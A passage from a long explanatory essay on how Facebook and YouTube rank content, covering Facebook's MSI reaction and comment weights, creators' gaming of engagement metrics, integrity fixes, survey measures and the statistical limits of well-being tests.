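Allen worried that Russian operatives could use the same method. He wrote that the networks' tactics were identical to those the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organization, used to reach large audiences in 2016. By his account, the tactic was older than MSI. Copying works under any formula that rewards past or predicted engagement without checking where a post came from.

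It was still common several years later. In 2021 and 2022, Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links. The Integrity Institute, an organization of people who have worked on platform safety, found that 60–80% of the entries failed at least one basic check, for example because the account was anonymous or the material was unoriginal.

### How YouTube creators learn what pays

YouTube creators also have reasons to adapt, but the evidence of what they changed is weaker. Ranking by watch time reduced the reward for misleading thumbnails, but it gave creators a reason to pad their videos or delay the part viewers came for.

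Even valued watch time can reward padding. Take a recipe video with invented figures:

| Version | Average minutes watched | Chance of a high rating | Expected valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Padded | 8 | 0.6 | 4.8 |

This assumes that the chance of a high rating doesn't depend on how long someone watches. The padded version wins even though viewers like it less, and it would win with any chance of a high rating above 0.5.

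YouTube knows that such tactics exist. In September 2026, Todd Beaupré described one that leaves a viewer waiting for a payoff that never comes. In 2021, a creator asked Cristos Goodrow whether watching half of a short video counted for more than watching a third of a longer one, to learn what length would do better. Neither example shows how many creators pad their videos or how much padding helps them.

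Creators also study their own traffic for signs that the ranking formula has changed. Mario Joos, who advises channels including MrBeast on keeping viewers, reported in November 2025 that views on seven major Shorts channels had dropped sharply starting September 7. He concluded that YouTube had switched from ranking by "expected watch time per impression" to "expected satisfied watch time per click from impressions". PPC Land, which covered his analysis, said YouTube had given no official explanation for the drop.

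Seven channels lost views at the same time, which is reasonable evidence that something changed but doesn't show what. YouTube had already included satisfaction in its ranking for years. One creator reported that old Shorts with steady audiences had suddenly stopped getting views, which could also mean that YouTube had begun to favour newer videos. Producers respond to the metric they believe is in use, and they may be wrong about it. A creator who accepts Joos's explanation might work on satisfying viewers, while one who blames the age of the videos might just upload more often.

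Creators can also ask for likes, since YouTube's ranking model has predicted likes as one sign of satisfaction. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 viewers like a video, and 30 do so if the creator asks. The model could count the extra likes as greater enjoyment. The baseline that Chang and colleagues use for Shorts wouldn't fully remove this error, because it doesn't account for what the creator says in the video. If every creator asked and viewers responded equally, the number of likes would rise without giving any creator an advantage.

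### Why a private survey is harder to game

There is little evidence that creators edit their videos to get better survey ratings. One reason may be that surveys are hard to exploit. A platform chooses survey respondents at random and can keep their answers private, whereas anyone can leave a comment and see how many others have.

A creator who asks 100 friends to comment can have 100 comments by the evening, but those friends can influence a survey only if they receive one. On the platform that Li and colleagues describe, survey answers are so rare that if each friend watches once, the creator can expect fewer than 0.01 additional answers. Asking the whole audience for five stars would reach the people who get a survey, but people surveyed about a video from last week may have forgotten the request.

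Secrecy also makes it hard to learn by trial and error. The editor of the local news page could see within hours that a quarrel had drawn more comments than a report on the council budget. A creator who can't see survey answers has to use changes in overall traffic to guess which edit raised the rating, and traffic depends on many other things.

Cunningham and colleagues also note that anyone can use controls such as the buttons for reporting or blocking an account at any time, and that people sometimes use them strategically to reduce the reach of posts they oppose. Some platforms therefore limit how much these signals count. Platforms have also explored giving users trust scores, which can help identify coordinated groups.

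Random sampling protects survey answers from manipulation better than it protects the predictions a platform makes from them. If a model has learned that videos with many likes usually get high ratings, a creator can raise a video's predicted rating by collecting likes, without influencing any survey answers. If viewers are no more satisfied than before, new survey answers should gradually correct the model, but the creator benefits until they do.

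## How Facebook revised the score and what limited the revisions

Lars Backstrom accepted that people would exploit any ranking formula, but he told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook had an integrity team to find the abuses and reduce them "as efficiently as possible". No formula that ranks billions of posts will be free of errors, but his defence depends on what Facebook did with the team's proposals. Facebook adopted some in full, but delayed others for more than a year or applied them only to certain subjects and countries.

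### From five points to zero for an angry reaction

In 2017, before MSI existed, Facebook gave each of its five new reaction emojis, including the angry one, the weight of five likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents. Staff reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and showed a stronger response. In public, the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

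Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Post for emphasizing anger when "love" and "haha" earned the same five points. Facebook gave anger no special bonus, but clicking "angry" still raised a post's score five times as much as liking it. Mark Zuckerberg once told a user that people could click "angry" to show they disliked something, although doing so would make Facebook show more posts like it.

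The table shows how Facebook changed the weights and how the changes would have affected the quarrel and the family photo from the earlier example. It assumes that the photo's four reactions were all "love" and that everything else stayed at its launch value.

| Date | Angry | Love | Quarrel | Family photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 303 | 140 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 297 | 136 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 282 | 126 |
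| Autumn 2020 | 0 | 2 | 273 | 128 |

When an angry reaction is worth zero points, the quarrel still scores well above the photo because of its long comments. The first cut of 2020 increased the quarrel's relative lead because the photo earned fewer points for its "love" reactions. Facebook would have had to cut a significant comment from 30 points to about 9 to put the photo first with the final reaction weights.

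Facebook took three years to cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, although employees had raised concerns early on. One warned that favouring "controversial" posts could lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, Facebook's researchers linked angry reactions to misinformation and found that political figures were using them as a weapon. That April, Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew disproportionately angry reactions, but it is unclear from the documents where it used this or what effect it had.

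By July 2019, staff were circulating a proposal to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like, or to nothing. A version from late that year would have kept "love" and "sad" at four points because they were safer. One employee considered this an easy fix that raised fewer policy concerns than trying to identify toxic comments. At the last minute, Facebook dropped the plan to apply it worldwide. "The voice of caution won out," an employee later wrote, because the company chose not to distinguish between emotions.

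Employees had reasons to be cautious. One pointed out that protests against a corrupt government may depend on posts that make people angry. But giving every emotion the same weight was also a choice, and the same emoji can mean different things in different places. In a December 2019 note that Metz describes, an employee wrote that people in Myanmar saw a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. Facebook's formula still counted it as a meaningful interaction.

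In 2020, further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. The launch weights had valued feedback partly because it encouraged people to post, so the finding was a problem even by that narrow reasoning. Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 points, and staff then considered 0 or 0.5 for "angry". They asked the communications department whether one of these would be "more externally defendable" before proposing zero on July 31. According to an internal post in mid-September, the change would take effect around October 1. "Love" and "sad" rose to two points.

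After the change, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence. User activity did not fall, and Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off after all.

Activity probably held up because removing angry reactions barely affected total MSI. In 2020, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. At 1.5 points each, the angry reactions were worth about 640 million points, or 1% of what likes were worth. Removing them could still matter a great deal for a post that had drawn thousands of them. Facebook changed other weights at about the same time, and Merrill and Oremus don't report how much misinformation fell or whether Facebook's data scientists measured the effect of the angry reaction separately.

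Facebook also lowered the weight on live video after it had caused problems. To encourage people to adopt the format, the company had set a weight that could reach 600 times the normal value. According to an internal document, this contributed to "ultra-rapid virality" for several low-quality videos. Facebook capped the weight at 60 as part of its emergency measures after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

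### Comments that no longer counted

Facebook could also change which interactions it counted by filtering some, such as comments, out of its measure of success. Demoting a post, as Facebook had done with engagement bait since December 2017, moves it down the feed, but the comments under it can still add to that measure.

The internal plan to filter engagement bait, bullying and excessive comments out of one version of MSI addressed this problem. In the changes planned for October 2020, Facebook also stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments. The launch formula had required five tokens for a "significant" comment, but shorter ones evidently earned points too. Merrill and Oremus report that a comment that was just a full stop was worth 15 likes until the change.

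Such comments were an easy way to game the ranking. If 100 members of a group each typed a full stop under a post, the post would gain 100 × 15 × 0.5 = 750 points, more than five times the total for the family photo. The new rule stopped this, but a page could still ask its followers to type two letters instead. No rule based on length could deal with long insults, so Facebook needed software that could recognise bullying in every language its users write in.

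Demotions had a flaw of their own. In 2019, a Facebook data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion. Facebook's usual penalty for a post it considered bad was to halve its score:

300 × 0.5 = 150
1,000,000,000 × 0.5 = 500,000,000

The first post would drop well down the feed, but the second would stay at the top. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." A penalty that multiplies the score works only if scores are fairly close together, and it had the least effect on the posts that the formula had overrated most.

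### Downstream MSI and the 2020 briefing

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. He wrote that harmful posts could go viral before Facebook caught them. His colleagues later focused on downstream MSI, the extra points a post got for interactions predicted further along a chain of reshares. After early tests on civic and health posts, Facebook reduced these points for both categories in spring 2020.

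Removing a term from the score has an advantage over demoting posts, because Facebook doesn't have to decide that any particular post is bad. In the earlier ranking example, the quarrel beat the family photo in a friend's feed by 0.82 to 0.70 because its score included 0.2 points for predicted reshares. Without those points, the quarrel scores 0.62 and the photo comes first.

But this happens only if Facebook's software recognises the quarrel as civic. BuzzFeed's list about white people or an argument about a school dress code might not qualify. The software also worked less well in some countries. If it recognised only 40% of political posts in a language, the other 60% would keep their extra points.

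The integrity team wanted to extend the change beyond civic and health posts, and beyond a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making changes. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented the idea to Zuckerberg and described his response in an April 2020 memo. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote. She said he was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

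Facebook employees later planned such a test in most of the countries the company considered most at risk of violence, leaving out the United States. This test, the *Big Levers* experiment mentioned earlier, would run for a month with three test groups and a control group, each containing 1% of users. Facebook would remove downstream MSI for all posts in the first group's feed, slow down posts that were spreading quickly through reshares in the second's, and demote posts that people had reshared more than once in the third's.

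The employees said they preferred measures that ignore what a post is about because their software missed many political posts in these countries, and because a general rule was easier to defend than judgements about individual posts. Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, where an employee reported that this reduced inflammatory content. But the team intended all three measures for crises, so feeds in calm countries would continue to reward long chains of reshares.

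### Why a successful repair could look like a failure

Zuckerberg's condition meant that Facebook judged changes to MSI by their effect on MSI. Suppose a repair worked perfectly, so that the quarrel disappeared from people's feeds and they responded to the family photo instead. At the launch weights, Facebook would lose 303 points and gain 140, so MSI would fall by more than half even though the feed had improved.

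The result would be different if Facebook corrected the count first. If 24 of the quarrel's 30 long comments are insults and Facebook stops counting them, the quarrel is worth (10 + 100 + 180) × 0.3 = 87 points, so replacing it with the photo raises MSI by 53. Filtering bullying out of the metric could therefore determine which ranking changes passed a launch test.

Zuckerberg's condition is defensible, because a change that reduces arguments might also reduce conversations between friends, and a company needs some way to notice. The condition, which comes from Stepanov's summary of a meeting, also allowed losses that weren't "material". But total MSI couldn't distinguish a loss of friendly conversation from a loss of insults. A survey of the people in the test might have.

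By the time of the briefing, Facebook also had reason to doubt that more MSI was good for business. In 2018, the metric had increased the number of daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed, according to an internal note from November 2019 that Metz describes. (Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook as a whole declined.) But by early 2019, the employees who ran ranking no longer thought that raising MSI was a good way to get people to visit the app more often. They expected better ranking of public content to do more.

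This doesn't prove that Facebook could have cut MSI without losing visits. People who already get plenty of comments may not visit more often when they get more, but they could still visit less often if they got fewer. Facebook would have needed to test a reduction to find out.

Facebook had, however, already put less emphasis on MSI for commercial reasons. In April 2018, it found that the metric was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. According to the 2019 note, Facebook could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September 2018, it had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" of this kind. Its willingness to compromise on MSI to protect daily use makes it harder to argue that the metric was too important to weaken for the sake of accuracy or civility.

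Repairs also stalled for reasons other than engagement. TIME describes work on a group of pages that accounted for 64% of the misinformation views that came from pages, but only 19% of all page views. A view of one of their posts was therefore about seven and a half times as likely to involve misinformation as a view of another page's post. After feedback from Zuckerberg, employees "deprioritized" this work in favour of projects with a "clearer integrity impact". The stated reason was about which repair would help most, though the figures suggest that this work was well targeted.

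### Asking readers what they thought

Even after changing the weights and filters, Facebook was still inferring value from people's behaviour. It also tested ways to use their judgements. One was the 2020 test in which using predicted "worth your time" answers cut views of misinformation by 12%. That test lasted only 15 days and covered only political posts, so publishers had little time or reason to adapt.

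The ranking example shows how such a term could help. Suppose Facebook leaves downstream MSI in place, so the quarrel leads by 0.82 to 0.70, and then adds:

w × P(worth your time)

If the friend is 70% likely to find the photo worth their time and 30% likely to find the quarrel worth it, the photo moves ahead at any w above 0.3. Facebook would only have to predict that the friend wouldn't value the quarrel, without identifying it as political, false or abusive. The approach fails when the prediction is wrong, or when the friend enjoys quarrels and would say they are worth the time.

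In 2019, Facebook also surveyed people on whether comments were of high or low quality, and built a model to predict their answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that better-rated comments involved less bullying and were more likely to get a "love" reaction, and that models using these surveys worked well in languages other than English. Such a model could distinguish "So sorry for your loss" from "You people are all idiots", which the launch formula had treated as equal. According to the title of one leaked document, staff used a survey about comments to evaluate changes to the MSI metric, which would have given them a standard other than MSI itself.

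The launch formula also gave readers many ways to raise a post's score but no reaction that lowered it. An angry reaction first added points and later added nothing. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists an internal proposal, "Providing Negative Feedback Should Be Easy", according to which easy negative feedback would be "game changing" for integrity work.

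By 2022, Facebook had tested a model that predicts whether someone will dislike a post. The model used light forms of negative feedback, such as clicking the X in a post's upper right corner. People used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, so engineers had far fewer examples to train the model on. The test group still had better results than the control group on several survey questions.

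| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Post was worth your time | +3.3% |
| Post helps to understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Post leads to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" | −8% to −10% |

This is better evidence than a fall in dislikes would have been, because Facebook trained the model on clicks but judged the result by asking people questions. The gains for political posts also suggest that people were not just hiding opinions they disagreed with, since hiding those opinions wouldn't obviously make political discussions more useful. However, Cunningham and colleagues don't report how the model affected MSI or daily use, or whether Facebook launched it for everyone.

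One defence against people who use negative feedback strategically is to look for dislikes from many different kinds of people. A post that annoys both political sides probably has some fault other than partisanship. Facebook found that negative reactions from a diverse audience, added up for each account, identified low-quality material. Using them improved answers to the question "is this high quality" by more than 2%.

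### Politics turned down and up again

In 2021, Facebook went further for political posts than it had in spring 2020. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company as saying that it stopped giving civic posts any weight for predicted comments and shares. In August, it announced that it was gradually expanding such tests. User surveys had prompted a wider effort to reduce politics in the feed, after criticism of how people had used Facebook to organise protests against the 2020 election result.

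Backstrom told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. More than a year earlier, the integrity team had proposed a similar change for all content. The new policy did not go that far, so a frightening crime story or an argument about parenting could still rank higher because of comments and shares.

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* tracked 40 American news organisations and 21 other pages, such as Walmart and the National Football League. Between 2021 and 2024, average reactions to news posts fell by about 78%, although the news organisations did not post less. Reactions to the other pages' posts rose by the same percentage. Low-quality news sources lost the most reactions, but high-quality ones lost heavily too.

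The researchers checked reactions against data on views, then used them to estimate how often Facebook showed people news. Their comparison with other pages makes it unlikely that a general decline of Facebook explains the 78% drop. But the drop reflects more than the loss of points for comments and shares, because Facebook also stopped recommending political groups in 2021 and closed its separate news tab in 2024.

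Downranking political content was a crude way to correct MSI. It reduced the reward for provocation, but a careful report on a hospital budget lost its points for comments just as an insulting post did. A publisher couldn't recover those points by writing better articles, though it might have been able to under a formula that relied on predicted "worth your time" answers.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, ended the policy in January 2025, after Donald Trump's election, and relaxed its moderation rules at the same time. Reactions to news rose, especially for low-quality sources. The recovery had begun around the November election, so some of it may reflect interest in the new government. The data end on February 13, only weeks after the policy ended. The study can't show whether Meta restored the old weights for comments and shares on political posts.

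### What Meta says it ranks for now

Conversation is still central to Meta's public account of how Facebook ranks posts. The system predicts how likely a person is to comment on a post and how likely the post is to start a back-and-forth discussion. It also predicts whether the person's friends will comment if the person shares it, which closely resembles the reasoning behind downstream MSI. Meta also uses surveys to estimate whether a post will be worth someone's time.

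Facebook's ranking has moved closer to YouTube's, since both now combine engagement with predicted survey answers. But Meta's description doesn't include the weight given to each. If a likely comment still counts for much more than a likely "worth your time" answer, the predicted answers will change the order of two posts only when their scores are otherwise nearly equal.

Evidence from the Los Angeles trial at which YouTube's Cristos Goodrow testified in February 2026 concerns Meta's goals rather than its ranking formula. Zuckerberg told the jury that he was "not trying to maximize the amount of time people spend every month", according to Block and Sulkin (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Courtroom Reckoning*. He acknowledged that Meta once had such goals. Eastern Eye's *Zuckerberg denies targeting teens* reports that he set targets for double-digit percentage increases in time spent in emails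 from 2014 and 2015.

Those emails predate MSI, so they don't contradict his 2018 statement that he expected time spent to fall. A 2022 document about Instagram is harder to dismiss. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle (2026) report in *Takeaways*, for CNN, that it gave "milestones" for average use to grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. The plaintiff's lawyer also showed the jury a document in which Adam Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, described a personal "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent.

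Zuckerberg replied that milestones were not goals. "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see," he said. He added that Meta now focuses on "utility and value" and uses time spent as a proxy to compare itself with competitors. A forecast differs from a target, but if managers expect good work to produce longer use, a team that shortens people's visits will have to explain why that counts as good work. The documents don't show how Instagram or Facebook weighted time in its ranking.

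The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March and awarded the plaintiff $6 million, according to Geo News' *Meta settles with teen during trial testing claims social media caused depression* (2026). Meta is appealing. In August, it agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle a separate case brought by American states, though it still denies wrongdoing, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*.

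The settlement limits use in ways that do not depend on a launch test. News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) reports that users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta will hide like and reaction counts by default. Teenagers will also be able to choose a chronological feed. An independent auditor will assess whether Meta has made the changes and whether they work. Meta can still choose the weights for all adults and for teenagers who keep the ordinary feed.

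## What independent surveys and long-running tests can reveal

To find out whether a new ranking formula works, an auditor needs a measure that the formula isn't designed to raise, such as people's answers about their well-being or the share of them who still visit two years later. If a platform starts ranking by predicted comments and comments rise by 10%, the cause could be better conversations or more quarrels, and the comment count can't show which. A survey that the ranking system already learns from is a weaker check, because the system will have favoured posts whose survey scores overstate their value.

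### How the redesigns looked before the leaks

Until 2021, outsiders knew roughly what Facebook and YouTube intended their redesigns to do, but not the results. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, reconstructed both redesigns from public posts, interviews, engineers' papers and an investor call. He treated them as attempts at alignment, meaning that each company tried to make its system pursue what was good for people. Facebook justified MSI with research on well-being. YouTube spoke only of satisfaction and responsibility, so Stray had to assume that satisfaction was close enough to well-being.

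Facebook told investors in 2018 that it would use a survey panel of thousands to count the interactions people "report to us as meaningful". Stray therefore described a system in which a model predicted meaningful interactions and a survey measured how many had occurred, which would have been a check on the model. Documents leaked a year after Stray wrote describe a points total instead, which counts a long comment whether or not anyone found it meaningful. Facebook may also have run the survey panel.

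Stray's main criticism was that neither company had published an evaluation of the results or any record of consulting the people affected. In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues still called MSI "an explicit proxy for well-being" and noted that no information about its outcomes had appeared. Facebook had been collecting such information since 2018.

### What Facebook's own surveys found

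The results in the table come from internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues, Hagey and Horwitz and Metz describe.

| Measure | Date | Result under MSI |
|---|---|---|
| People reporting the highest level of satisfaction | 2018 holdout test | Up 0.5% |
| Satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed important people | 2019 document | No significant change, or barely significant |
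| General well-being of 100,000 people, compared with a six-month holdout | 2018 | No difference |
| Users' opinion of their feed's quality | Summer 2018 | Many said it had fallen |
| People using Facebook each day | August 2018 tests | Mostly up |
| People using the Android app each day in India | April 2018 | Down |

The satisfaction gain was tiny. If 200 of every 1,000 users chose the top answer under the old ranking, a 0.5% increase would raise that number to 201. The measure also leaves out everyone who chose a lower answer, so the number of dissatisfied people could rise from 100 to 120 while the top group grew from 200 to 201.

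The summer surveys don't necessarily contradict this small gain, because they measured something different. A holdout test compares two rankings at the same time, whereas people who say their feed has got worse are comparing it with the one they remember. Since the holdout group also saw whatever publishers wrote for the new ranking, everyone's feed could have become worse while people under MSI stayed slightly more satisfied than the holdout group. But the surveys had no comparison group, so they can't show that MSI caused the decline. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how many people complained or how Facebook worded the question.

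MSI probably made little difference to the average reader's satisfaction compared with the old ranking of the same posts. The surveys don't show how much it changed the posts themselves.

The loss in India shows how a worldwide average can hide a local loss. Several platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe often saw large differences between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users, though others thought such differences were rare. Facebook responded to the loss in India by recommending more video there. That could restore daily use without showing whether people valued the video or had valued the conversations.

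### Whether people spent more or less time

The Wall Street Journal's and CNN's accounts of the documents also appear to differ on whether time spent on Facebook rose or fell. Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent on the platform declined, as Facebook had predicted. Metz, citing the November 2019 internal note, writes that MSI increased the time users spent looking at their News Feeds.

Both can be right, because people also spend time on Facebook outside the feed, including on separate pages for video. If someone spends 40 minutes a day in the feed and 20 elsewhere on Facebook, and MSI raises their feed time to 42 minutes but lowers their time elsewhere to 16, then their feed time rises by 5% while their total time falls by about 3%. Since the feed accounts for most of the time people spend on Facebook, the loss elsewhere would have to be fairly steep. The periods also differ, since Hagey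 and Horwitz refer to tests in August 2018 and the note looks back over the whole year. Neither article gives the size of the change, so this explanation is plausible but not certain.

A better-known figure, Facebook's cut of roughly 50 million hours a day (about 5%) in time spent, doesn't measure the effect of the new feed ranking, which launched in January 2018. Facebook announced the cut with its results for the last quarter of 2017, as Nieman Lab reported. In the passage that Stray quotes, Facebook attributed it to new video recommendations and "other quality changes" during that quarter.

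### Why a month can be too short

Facebook tested its quality filters by switching some of them off for a random group of users. The filters for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements, made the most difference. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the group was more active by most measures after one month, and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, the group was less active than other users.

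A company that judged the filters after a month would have removed them. Six months, the length of the MSI holdout in the well-being survey, might also have been too short. If the 0.4% advantage had shrunk by 0.05 percentage points every month, it would have lasted until the ninth month.

The two-year result may still understate the filters' effect. Only a small group lost them, so producers had no reason to make more clickbait, as some surely would if Facebook removed the filters for everyone. The test also measured activity, which is not the same as value to users. But a decline in activity over two years is better evidence about value than a gain over one month, because people have had time to tire of what they see.

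YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted videos in the style of the tabloid press. One, called "World's Worst Parents", had a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove. In a 2017 book that Stray quotes, Cristos Goodrow says that total watch time was down by half a percent after three weeks. This was a large loss for a company whose engineers were looking for changes that might add 0.2%. After three months, watch time was higher than before the change. Goodrow thought that people had gone looking for more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were harder to find.

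In 2021, YouTube described what appears to be the same change as a 0.5% increase in watch time over two and a half months. The accounts are easy to reconcile if 0.5% was the gain by the end of that period. If it was the average for the whole period, watch time in the later weeks must have been up nearly 0.9% to offset the early loss. YouTube published neither the weekly figures nor the viewers' satisfaction ratings, and companies have more reason to publicize a responsible decision that helped the business than one that didn't.

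Some effects of ranking may take longer to appear than any test lasts. *Is Ranking Good?*, an internal Facebook presentation from May 2018 that Cameron and colleagues released, concedes that people use Facebook less as soon as it stops ranking their feeds. But it argues that ranking also changed what friendship on Facebook meant. In this account, people readily accept friend requests from people they barely know because the feed hides dull posts, and they then share less about their own lives. Other Facebook employees disagreed in the comments. If the argument is right, a test that suddenly gives people a chronological feed is biased against that feed, because they see every post from friends they might never have added without ranking.

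### How small an effect a survey can detect

Facebook's finding of "no difference" in well-being sounds reassuring, but a survey can miss a real effect. The number of people it needs depends on the size of the effect, which researchers often express in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which limits false alarms to one test in twenty when there is no effect. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning the survey would detect a real effect of size d four times out of five.

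| Effect in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to ranking typically move well-being, polarization and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. These sample sizes count only people who answer, so at the 2% response rate of the video surveys described earlier, getting 157,000 answers would mean sending almost eight million surveys.

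With 100,000 respondents, Facebook's survey could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.018 if half of them were in the holdout. If only 5,000 were, which is plausible because companies keep holdouts small, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about 0.04. The result therefore makes a large average effect on individual readers over six months unlikely, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones.

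A small average effect can still matter. A common survey question asks people how satisfied they are with life as a whole, from 0 to 10. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 and a ranking change lowers one person in 50 by a full point, the average falls by 0.02 points, or 0.01 standard deviations. On a platform with two billion users, 40 million people would each be a full point less satisfied.

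Harm may also fall mostly on vulnerable users, such as people with an eating disorder whose feeds fill with diet videos. Suppose 2% of users lose half a standard deviation and nobody else is affected. The average effect is again 0.01, so a general survey needs 157,000 people per group. Researchers who could identify the vulnerable users beforehand would need only about 63 per group. They would have to specify the subgroup in advance, because checking 20 unaffected subgroups separately gives about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect by luck.

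One platform at the workshop advised that "a narrow scope works," since it's possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but hard to raise general well-being. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no measurable effect on well-being. In a 2020 experiment, it also found from users' reports that recent changes had made bullying less severe but no less common. Software that counts abusive words could easily miss the change in severity. But a platform can improve a narrow measure without improving much else. For example, it can lower the share of people who report seeing nudity just by giving more weight to a nudity filter.

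Deactivating Facebook, a much larger change, has had measurable effects. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some people to leave the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those people reported higher well-being and became less politically polarized, but they also knew less about the news. The experiment compared Facebook with no Facebook, so it can't isolate the effect of MSI. MSI had been in place for most of that year, but the old ranking might have produced the same result.

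### Asking people to look back

Surveys about well-being are slow and imprecise, and people answer surveys about single posts before they have had time to think. As a middle option, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of what the platform recommended to them over the past month and how they used it, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how well it matched their goals. Some technology companies have used versions of this, known as "the regret test".

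Of all these surveys, this one comes closest to asking for a considered judgement. Because each answer covers a whole month, it would be a poor signal for ranking any particular video, but producers would also find it hard to influence. The company could influence answers more easily, by choosing how to summarise a user's viewing. A summary that lists six hours of "learning and news" will get more favourable answers than one that lists the titles of 90 videos watched after midnight.

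Outsiders can run some of these checks. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California has replicated many of Meta's survey findings about bad experiences, such as those with political content. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experimental feed that researchers worked on with Meta, which responds to participants' feedback over several months. Participants opt in, so they may care more about their feeds than most people do.

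### Approval from both political sides

A platform can also look at who responds to a post. An internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 found that content was much better when its audience was politically mixed. People engaged less with bullying comments, and the language was more helpful and respectful. Twitter applied a similar idea to the notes users write to correct misleading tweets. It favoured notes that people with opposing views rated as helpful. In 2022, its researchers found that these notes were rated more helpful and were better at correcting false information.

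A simple version scores a post by its approval rate on whichever side likes it less.

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to a right-wing politician | 70% | 6% | 38% | 6% |
| Guide to a new bus timetable | 30% | 32% | 31% | 30% |

Ranking by the average puts the insult first, while ranking by the lower figure puts the guide far ahead. But the platform has to count approval, not just activity. An article about abortion can attract hundreds of furious comments from each side, which would look like broad appeal if the platform only counted comments.

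Partisans could defeat the measure by creating accounts that follow the other side's pages. The platform would classify these accounts as opponents, and the partisans could use them to approve their own posts. More simply, producers could attack people whom both sides dislike. Even if nobody cheats, a post can be valuable to a few people and leave everyone else indifferent. For example, advice on a rare disease won't win approval across the political spectrum, because most people will never need it.

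### Inferring value from one trusted signal

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) propose a way to estimate how much each kind of engagement reveals about value without choosing the weights by hand. They start from an anchor, an action whose meaning they assume. On Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users never click it on a tweet they value. They applied the method to three days of data on Twitter's notifications recommending tweets, covering millions of users.

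The basic logic is a division:

share not valued = rate of "See less often" after an action / rate of "See less often" after that action on tweets people don't value

Suppose people click the button on 1.4% of the notifications they open, and would click it on 4% if they valued none of the tweets. Then they don't value 1.4/4, or 35%, of the tweets they open, and they value the other 65%.

The denominator is hard to get right because people rarely reject a tweet before looking at it. If people clicked the button on only 2% of all unvalued tweets, opened or not, an analyst using that figure would conclude that people don't value 70% of the tweets they open, and that opening a tweet suggests they don't value it. Milli and colleagues made this kind of mistake in an early version. They corrected it by adding to the model that opening a tweet makes a click on the button more likely.

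To estimate the rates they couldn't observe, they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others, which is a rough guess, as they acknowledge. The model then produced these estimates, against a starting assumption of 50%:

| Action | Chance that the user values the tweet |
|---|---|
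| Clicking on the notification | 65% |
| Watching a video in the tweet | 77% |
| Following a link | 84% |
| Replying | 93% |
| Staying on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

The order looks reasonable, but there is some reason to doubt the figure for replies. Milli and colleagues point out that people may reply to a tweet because it makes them angry. People who enjoy a fight, or can't resist one, seldom ask to see fewer tweets like the one that provoked them, so the model counts their angry replies as a sign of value. A producer could exploit this by provoking people enough to reply but not enough to click "See less often." The producer's opponents could click that button on tweets they want to bury, as people already do with other controls. A product team could also make the button harder to find, and the drop in clicks would look like an increase in value until someone re-estimated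 the model.

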